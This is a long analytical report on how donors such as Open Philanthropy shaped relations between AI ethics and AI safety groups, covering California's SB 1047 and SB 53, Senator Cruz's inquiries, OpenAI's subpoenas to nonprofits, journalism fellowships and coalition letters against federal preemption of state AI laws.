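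AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates harms from automated systems, later came closer than most to explaining its distance from the AI safety camp. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object mainly to effective altruists' calculation that even a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction outweighs any harm to people now alive. They argue that the probabilities are guesses and that the calculation leaves no room for rights that nobody may trade away. As long as such frameworks dominate, they write, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

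They do mention money, saying that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, "receive outsized resources". They also cite the fellow in Martin Heinrich's office as an example of the movement's influence. But these points come after their philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on the movement's wealth. They also don't say that AlgorithmWatch ever refused to sign a letter or support a bill.

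These accounts suggest that disagreement over the danger mattered most, followed by bad treatment and rivalry for attention. Distrust of the donors probably made people less willing to overcome these obstacles, but it is hard to find a case where distrust was the only obstacle.

### Who backed California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 offers better evidence than the letters because organisations formally told the legislature whether they supported it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in early 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing power. It required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Amendments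 proposed in June would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an approved auditor before using or releasing such a model.

*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its June hearing, denied that the bill created a licensing regime. But developers would have had to obtain a certificate before release, which would have felt fairly close to licensing. The bill at least had a definite threshold, which the argument between Raji and Open Philanthropy over licensing had lacked.

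California's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement from 2023 in explaining why the bill was needed. When the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that the threats had no basis in reality, the committee responded by citing the extinction statement and public statements by industry leaders and academics.

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help to draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the advocacy arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice was a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI". Economic Security California Action campaigned against concentrated economic power, and it told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies depended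 on. It supported the bill partly because the bill would have banned price discrimination by cloud companies and developers, an argument that could easily have come from an AI ethics group.

Only the first sponsor had a reported link to Open Philanthropy. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and mentioned no such funding for the other two sponsors. A grant to the center is not a grant to its Action Fund, though the two were close enough that the Senate committee used their names interchangeably.

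Between the two committees' lists, the opposition more than doubled while support barely changed.

| Position on SB 1047 | Senate committee, spring 2024 | Assembly committee, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Support, including the three sponsors | 40 | 39 |
| Support if amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose | 9 | 19 |

Many of the supporters were small technology companies or AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. By June the supporters also included the Latino Community Foundation and the California council of the Service Employees International Union, a large labour union. All the opponents represented businesses, including some with no obvious stake in AI, such as land title companies.

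The two organisations in the "support if amended" row were the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which both campaign on surveillance and digital rights. They took this position eight months after Bordelon's article. The analysis doesn't record what changes they wanted, but their condition concerned the bill and not its sponsors. A group that refused on principle to back a bill alongside Open Philanthropy's grantees would have had no reason to offer support in return for amendments.

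AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of AI companies, is missing from both sides of the June list, as are DAIR and the ACLU. Their absence doesn't show that they objected to the sponsors. The Future of Life Institute, for example, was listed as a supporter in the spring but was gone by June, along with a district council of ironworkers and three others. The institute had organised the pause letter and asked the Senate committee for stricter auditing, so it is very unlikely that the Center for AI Safety's donors deterred it. Perhaps it didn't send a new letter after the amendments.

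The institute had also warned the Senate committee about donors. SB 1047 would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and the state could have accepted private gifts to pay for it. The institute argued that the gifts would probably come from large AI companies and could lead to regulatory capture even if nobody intended it. It asked for limits on donors' influence and for public money where possible. The institute, an AI safety group whose own donors included a billionaire's foundation, was making much the same argument that critics had made about the fellowships.

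### The argument over the sponsors' money

Investors and their allies opposed the bill and used its sponsors' connections against it. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things", Goldman reported. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article in a technology publication, described the Center for AI Safety as a group based on effective altruism that had drafted the bill "in all but name". It also claimed that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill.

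The charge about drafting is partly true. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a defender of the bill credited all three of its sponsors with much of its detail and support. The claim about who opposed the bill was wrong because it disregarded unions and digital rights groups. The sponsors also differed over how much to emphasize extinction. The Center for AI Safety quoted its 2023 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), Wiener and the leaders of Encode Justice and Economic Security California said they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction.

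Supporters of the bill also made accusations about money. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would "shackle open-source development", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). She feared that developers would not build on models that somebody else might have to shut down, and that academic research would suffer most. Lovely pointed out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's fiercest opponent, had recently backed Li's start-up. Readers were entitled to know that, but the June amendments were a better answer to Li, because they limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's own control.

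SB 1047, like licensing in 2023, put an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy at odds with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, while Anthropic asked for extensive changes. The most important change would have let developers design their own safety plans and held them liable only if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. This proposal disappointed AI safety groups, and Wiener was reluctant to accept all of it. Moskovitz still owned part of Anthropic at the time, so the Center's sponsorship is some evidence against the charge that his philanthropy served his investments.

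People concerned with present harms had less reason to fear that SB 1047 would use up the legislature's time. Wiener told Goldman that other bills that year dealt with algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." One of these, on discrimination by automated decision systems, came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also chaired the Assembly committee that wrote favourably about SB 1047. The California legislature could take up both subjects in one session, while Venkatasubramanian had doubted that Congress would.

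Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, where Mitchell also worked, said the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions. But he objected that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of how people build AI. Public bodies, charities and loose groups of researchers also train models, he said, and rules written for large companies would fit them badly. In the remarks Goldman quoted, he did not mention the sponsors or their donors.

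Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The next year Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were again among the sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters included TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media, neither of which was on the 2024 lists. The change of sponsor may have helped attract them, but SB 53 also required less of developers, so their support doesn't show that the old sponsor's funding had kept them away.

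## How politicians and AI companies took up the funding charge, 2024–2026

While California was debating SB 1047, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the complaint about AI fellows against the Biden administration. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, asking who was carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. He cited Bordelon's October 2023 article in the third footnote of each letter as evidence that critics had "reasonable concerns" about the fellows. Cruz wanted looser rules for AI companies, although several of those critics wanted stricter ones.

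### Cruz's questions to four agencies

In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task the order set for its first 180 days, after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work. In the NSF letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he suggested that agencies had borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He cited Eric Schmidt's support for staff in the White House science office and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced the inquiry in the same terms.

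Schmidt and Moskovitz were both spending their own fortunes, not company money. Schmidt had left Google and Moskovitz had left Facebook. The best support for Cruz's conclusion was Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which Cruz did not mention. He named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a former job is weaker evidence of influence than a current salary.

Cruz's questions were better than his conclusion. He asked each agency to name everyone working there under the Act or a similar scheme, describe their work and hand over the written agreements. The agreements would have shown which people the agency got at no cost, though not necessarily which donor funded the home organisation. He also asked how many employees had taken on AI work in addition to their other duties, which would have tested the more ordinary explanation that existing staff met the deadlines.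 He gave the agencies two weeks to answer, a very short time for the NSF, which was seeking money to help support 1,630 such positions.

None of the four agencies seems to have published an answer. Committee staff had already approached all of them informally and heard nothing. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* suggested that the letters could start a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason to pursue the matter. When the Washington Examiner quoted the letters in April 2026, it mentioned no replies, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

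Cruz also used the letters to attack one of the AI ethics camp's main causes, calling "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing algorithms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics in the article Cruz cited, had helped write the White House blueprint that set out protections against algorithmic discrimination.

### RAND, a British centre and a privacy group

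Cruz's letter to RAND in September 2024 was mostly about speech. He accused RAND of helping the administration censor Americans, citing two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation and a RAND paper that discussed rules for moderating AI-generated content. He saw RAND's role in the executive order as part of the same effort. Cruz objected that RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees, paid too much attention to misinformation, whereas Deborah Raji had feared in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's network would distract lawmakers from it.

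Cruz's account of the money contained mistakes. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee released, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also told RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Matheny had left nine months earlier. The letter cites Brian Chen's critique of the idea of "AI safety", published in Tech Policy Press, only as the source for a quotation from Vice President Kamala Harris, who had defined AI risks as including both threats to all humanity and threats to vulnerable groups. Cruz took this broad definition as a sign that officials wanted to control what people could say.

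Among other things, he asked RAND to identify everyone whose pay for work there had come from another organisation since January 2021. This request was central to the funding dispute because it would have covered any Horizon fellows. RAND does not appear to have published a reply. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had given technical advice when policymakers asked.

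Two months later Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should register as a foreign agent. In his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The centre is much better known for its work on the dangers of the most advanced systems, which was also the subject of the conference Cruz was objecting to. The centre told Reuters it was aware of his request.

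In April 2025 Cruz turned to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington group that promotes work on bias and equity in AI. This time the money was public, from NSF and Department of Energy grants that the forum had won in February 2024 and announced as support for Biden's order. After Trump rescinded the order and told agencies to end equity-related grants, the forum retitled the announcement and removed its references to equity. Cruz called this "Orwellian" in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). He asked for a list of every web page the forum had changed since the 2024 election, and for records of the grants, of its meetings about AI and of its work with a group of more than 200 state lawmakers.

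The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* called the forum a "woke AI nonprofit" and said it had spent federal money on lobbying for left-wing state laws. Cruz was more cautious in the letter, where he only wondered how far the grants had influenced the forum's work in the states. The NSF grant was for a research network on sharing data without exposing private information. The forum had already dropped the lawmakers' group in February, saying it wanted to avoid "misperceptions" about its mission. It does not seem to have answered Cruz publicly.

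Other Republicans have since focused on foreign donors. In July 2026, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked money behind opposition to AI and data centres, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). They relied largely on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. They named Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds socialist groups, but did not mention Open Philanthropy.

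### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", scaring people about AI to win laws that would burden smaller companies with paperwork. Raji had said something similar about licensing two years earlier. In the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) noted that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53, but doubted that a really sophisticated strategy would involve making an enemy of the federal government.

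In November Sacks wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI. As evidence that the spending had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, of whom Open Philanthropy was by far the largest.

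The $1 billion figure depends on what one counts. In a post on X, reproduced on a bookmarks page called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt started from two summaries of public data that came to $500 million and $883 million. She added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which took both totals past $1 billion. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, later counted $5.9 billion over six years, but it included spending on left-of-centre political causes.

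Sacks's term "propaganda money" is also a poor description of much of the sum. Weiss-Blatt counted money for studying the risks of AI as well as for campaigning about them. AlgorithmWatch, a critic of effective altruism, put Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research alone at $336 million. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and AI companies do a good deal of it themselves.

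The poll does not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since China and the United States differ in many other ways. A better test is whether extinction ranks near the top of Americans' worries about AI, as it should if donors concerned with extinction had created the public's distrust. Zeff cited a study in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg and added that the support of rich people is not an argument against taking a risk seriously. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and also posed "unprecedented risks", and said that leaders of both parties shared this view.

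Weiss-Blatt also argues that effective altruism's founders planned from the start to mislead donors. *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt, collects old forum posts in which prominent effective altruists and their allies discussed attracting people with global poverty and introducing them to AI risk later. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI risk charities should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The posts are good evidence that some members wanted to play down AI. They are weaker evidence that the founders planned this, because many of the writers held no position of authority and several were complaining about the practice.

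They are also hard to reconcile with Sacks's first accusation. If effective altruists were privately preoccupied with AI catastrophe in 2012, years before Anthropic existed, they did not invent the danger to help Anthropic sell its products.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun using the courts to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from nonprofit control, and several nonprofits had opposed the same change. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders for documents or testimony, to at least seven of them. They included the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, a local charity called the San Francisco Foundation, and Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53.

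OpenAI's subpoenas to AI nonprofits asked for communications involving Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the timing of the criticism "raised transparency questions about who was funding" the critics and whether they were coordinating. *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI's executives suspected Moskovitz of backing critics too.

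It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask some subpoena recipients whether Musk funded them, since he is suing the company and his foundation had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI asked for much more than funding information, including Encode's private communications about SB 53, a bill that was not part of Musk's lawsuit. It also asked the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, for communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

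Nathan Calvin of Encode denied that Musk had funded the group or had anything to do with SB 53, and said they had never spoken. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he conceded that a request limited to funders and contacts with Musk might have been in good faith. Kwon answered that OpenAI was preserving evidence and that sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was routine. He said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Zeff reported that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill.

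OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Critics of the Horizon fellowships had used the same language, but they couldn't compel anyone to answer. In The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, recipients and legal experts said the subpoenas looked like intimidation and imposed real costs. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

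The theory of a single hidden backer fitted some of the recipients poorly, including the San Francisco Foundation. In NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, explained that it had criticized OpenAI because the company built up its assets for a charitable purpose and the foundation cares about what happens to charitable assets. Holding that view does not require any belief about extinction or any money from Musk.

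Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation from the company they were criticizing. Researchers had similarly asked Bordelon for anonymity in 2023 because they feared losing grants from funders linked to effective altruism.

### Reporters on outside pay

The NBC News story about the subpoenas led to another funding dispute. The reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters to work in newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was one of Tarbell's donors. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately and that NBC had added a disclosure.

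OpenAI was right about the disclosure. NBC should have told readers from the start that the subpoenaed nonprofit it was covering helps to pay the reporter. The omission does not make the story wrong, and Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, pointed out that OpenAI had not addressed the story's findings. He said Tarbell never directs its fellows' coverage, and people at three of the host organisations told Tani that their own editors were in charge. Congressional offices had said much the same about Horizon's fellows.

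The conservative Washington Examiner had covered the fellowship a few weeks earlier in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was Tarbell's largest donor and that the 2025 class had 16 fellows, up from seven. It presented the fellows' articles as amplifying the donors' worries, but the topics it listed included deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, chatbots that encourage eating disorders and data centres' energy use. Raji and her colleagues had wanted more attention for harms of this kind. If these articles count as Open Philanthropy's influence, then some of its money was drawing attention to present harms.

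Tani found that the Tarbell fellows had produced scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also wrote, incorrectly, that the fellows in the Horizon story had worked for Senate Democrats; two of the four senators in Bordelon's article were Republicans.

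### The replies of Horizon and Ben Buchanan

The Washington Examiner's November 2025 report on Horizon repeated some of the 2023 material, including Tim Stretton's remark about the AI industry putting its staff into Congress and the mistaken claim that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act covers congressional fellows. Horizon told the Examiner that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices alone decide what the fellows do. It added that its fellows and its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum.

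Some evidence supports what it said about the fellows. The Examiner noted that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. In August 2026 Horizon ran a careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Donor-advised funds make its claim about the donors impossible to check.

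In April 2026 the Examiner used government records to argue that people from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, had shaped Biden's AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Matheny, CSET's founder, moved to the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who worked on the chip export controls.

Buchanan replied that he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government. He said both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The government covered his salary, so the remaining charge is that he had a job to return to at a centre that depended on one donor, and that the donor had invested in Anthropic. That tie is worth disclosing, but it is much less serious than a donor paying for a policy.

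### Whose interests the money served

In 2023 the critics feared that Open Philanthropy's money would protect the leading AI companies from competition. By 2025 Sacks and OpenAI were complaining that such money was hampering AI companies. Cruz made both arguments about Biden's order, writing that it would "chill AI innovation" and protect established firms. Both can be true, since costly rules may ruin a start-up but not a large company. But the order's reporting threshold was so high that few start-ups would have had to report anything.

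The financial ties support the earlier version of the charge, though mainly for Anthropic. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic until 2025, and the company supported export controls and SB 53, as did many people in Open Philanthropy's network. The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against that version, since it put an Open Philanthropy grantee at odds with Anthropic. OpenAI's subpoenas show that the company regarded its nonprofit critics as a hindrance, although several of them had no known connection to Open Philanthropy.

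The two versions conflict less when the companies are considered separately, because OpenAI may object to a rule that suits Anthropic. Most of this evidence is consistent with the donors believing AI was dangerous and funding people who wanted to restrain it, regardless of which company benefited. It does not rule out a conflict of interest while Moskovitz held the shares.

Even this distinction may not last. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), another hostile article, warned that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have more than $100 billion to give away. It said that over 1,200 of them had just signed a statement asking the White House to slow their own companies down. If these employees give to AI safety groups, the profits of AI companies will fund efforts to restrain those companies.

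The attacks gave the two camps some reason to work together. Cruz made little distinction between work on bias and work on catastrophic risks, so an AI ethics group could not expect to avoid his attacks by keeping its distance from AI safety groups. OpenAI subpoenaed a local charity as well as the Future of Life Institute, and organisations facing the same legal demand have a practical interest in helping one another resist it.

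But a group can also protect itself by avoiding whatever is being criticised. An ethics group may refuse to appear beside Moskovitz's grantees, and a safety group that wants Republican votes may drop any mention of equity, as the Future of Privacy Forum did. Amy Kremer, a Trump ally, took over Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation that had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project, and some of Trump's supporters wondered whether it was astroturf. She answered in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was. The subpoenas may also make groups warier of planning together in writing, since OpenAI had demanded Encode's messages about a bill that Encode was supporting alongside other organisations.

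## Joint letters and campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill. AI ethics groups and AI safety groups both had reason to oppose it. The ban threatened rules against algorithmic discrimination, which ethics groups had spent years campaigning for, and the state bills on dangerous models that safety groups supported.

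Many conservatives also opposed the ban on state AI laws. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 Republican state lawmakers, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter against it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opponents ranging from Senator Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding exemptions, but his deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

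Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through a defence bill, and in June 2026 through a House bill. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group with no known link to Open Philanthropy, organised joint letters throughout, sending five similar ones in 13 months. Comparing them shows which signatories stayed, left or joined.

### Who signed in July 2025

Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) was the third letter. It went to President Trump on 23 July, after reports that his AI Action Plan would revive preemption. The list of signatories has 145 lines, but National Nurses United appears twice, which leaves 144 organisations. Sorting them by their main work gives this rough picture:

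| Main work | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics, privacy and digital rights | 18 | DAIR, Data & Society, EPIC |
| Civil rights, including the rights of women, immigrants and disabled people | 25 | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, UnidosUS |
| AI safety | 1 | Encode AI |
| Other | 100 | Unions, arts bodies, consumer, children's and environmental groups |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, is under "other" but could count as an AI ethics group. Encode AI, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed, wants AI to be "equitable" as well as safe. Reclassifying a few organisations would not change the main result that about 30 percent of the signatories were ethics or civil rights groups and almost none were safety groups.

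Only one signatory, the Center for Democracy and Technology, appears in the records of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships. It hosted one of the first 15 fellows. Other signatories have probably received Open Philanthropy money too, because Open Philanthropy has also made grants in fields such as criminal justice reform, where several of them work. Donor-advised funds can hide further gifts.

So few safety groups signed the July letter that it provides little evidence of whether ethics groups would sign beside Open Philanthropy's grantees. The two earlier letters provide better evidence because Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies for AI safeguards, signed both. Coefficient Giving is one of ARI's main funders, according to *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, thenote.app's summary of a hostile article.

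### Who came and went

Demand Progress sent the first letter to the House on 19 May 2025 and the second to the Senate on 25 June. Its *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the fourth letter, concerned the defence bill. Its *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the fifth, concerned the House bill. The table covers three groups on the safety side and two on the ethics side.

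| Letter | Signatories | ARI | Encode AI | Alliance for Secure AI | AI Now | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 142 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| June 2025 | 143 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| July 2025 | 144 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| November 2025 | About 255 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| June 2026 | About 138 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

DAIR's signature is the most interesting because its founder, Timnit Gebru, had attacked Moskovitz and other billionaires in 2022 for funding AI safety. In May 2025 DAIR signed the same letter as ARI. It signed again in late June, when it could already have seen ARI's name on the May letter. This suggests that even a severe critic of Open Philanthropy's money would sign beside one of its reported grantees when it agreed with the text. But Demand Progress may have carried names over from one letter to the next, and DAIR may not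 have known who funded ARI.

AI Now did not sign the first three letters but signed the fourth, as did the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that argues for a cautious approach to AI. The thenote.app summary lists the alliance as another group that depends on Coefficient Giving. If AI Now had been avoiding groups with that funding, it would have had more reason to sign earlier, before the alliance joined.

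The departures are harder to interpret because none of the groups in the table publicly explained why they missed a letter. ARI still opposed preemption, and published a letter from state lawmakers against the House bill two days before the fifth Demand Progress letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also opposed preemption in its own letter. DAIR, EPIC, the Leadership Conference and the Center for Democracy and Technology are all missing from the June 2026 list, so there is no reason to connect DAIR's absence with any particular funder.

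The lists are also a little unreliable. The June 2026 list includes several bare web addresses and an entry for the "Minnesota House of Representatives", presumably because one of its members signed.

Signing a joint letter required little compromise from either camp. The first four letters mostly describe discrimination, sexualised chatbots and deepfakes, but also mention cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. In the first two, the signatories acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) named Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth among the signatories, and its *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* named unions, consumer groups and environmentalists, but neither press release named a safety group.

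### Why groups said they joined

Signatories that explained their decision to sign cited concerns about the policy. EPIC (2025) announced that it had joined the first letter and quoted a passage about discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR Joins 130+ Groups Opposing Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2026) said the group joined the fifth letter because of risks to young people and women, discrimination, cybersecurity and consumer harm. Ben Winters, who had criticised Eric Schmidt's funding of White House staff in 2022, later moved to the Consumer Federation of America. In its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), he objected that the bill would let AI companies do whatever they wanted while often preventing states from protecting people.

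A petition against the 2025 ban is a better test of whether funding kept groups apart, because its organisers had to work together. ARI, Public Citizen and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies, ran it and gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks. MacKenzie quoted all three groups in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Brad Carson, ARI's president, was worried about the ban's effect on transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech called the ban "a gift to Big Tech, full stop". Ilana Beller of Public Citizen said states had acted while the federal government had done almost nothing.

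Public Citizen, a group from the ethics side that had helped hold the 2023 civil rights briefing, ran the campaign with ARI, a reported grantee of Open Philanthropy. ARI's funding evidently did not deter it. But joining the campaign required very little of Public Citizen, since it already opposed the ban and an AI ethics group could have given the same reasons as Carson.

Concerns about catastrophe were more prominent in a letter that whistleblower organisations sent to congressional leaders in December 2025. Ten organisations and seven individuals signed the letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, work to protect people who report wrongdoing in any industry. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, former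 OpenAI employees who had called for more protection for AI whistleblowers, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI.

The whistleblower groups argued that preemption would leave employees with a right to report violations of laws that no longer existed. They singled out California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, because it protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when the company has broken no law. This gave them a reason to care about SB 53 whether or not they shared Russell's view of how likely a catastrophe was. They also supported a federal whistleblower bill but refused in advance to accept it in exchange for preemption.

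A letter in April 2026 gave funding as a reason to reject an endorsement, but the money came from the AI industry rather than Open Philanthropy. Woolf reported that technology companies and executives had pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. One of them, Leading the Future, later endorsed several House Democrats. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) urged Democrats including Yvette Clarke and Josh Gottheimer to disavow the endorsement. Thirteen other organisations joined the letter, and their work covers children's safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety.

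The coalition pointed out that leaders of OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given Leading the Future more than $50 million. It also objected to the super PAC's support for preemption. Safety groups that object to Leading the Future's donors can hardly call questions about their own donors unfair.

### The declaration that followed New Orleans

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. The guests included progressive organisers, union representatives, religious leaders and Trump supporters. The guests did not know who else was coming, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarises a report in The Verge. The institute had invited technology executives to a similar conference in 2017 but excluded them from this one. Emilia Javorsky, one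 of its directors, said corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* came out on 4 March 2026. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others would protect children from manipulative chatbots, require labels on AI-generated content, make developers liable for defects and prevent AI monopolies. Since then, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

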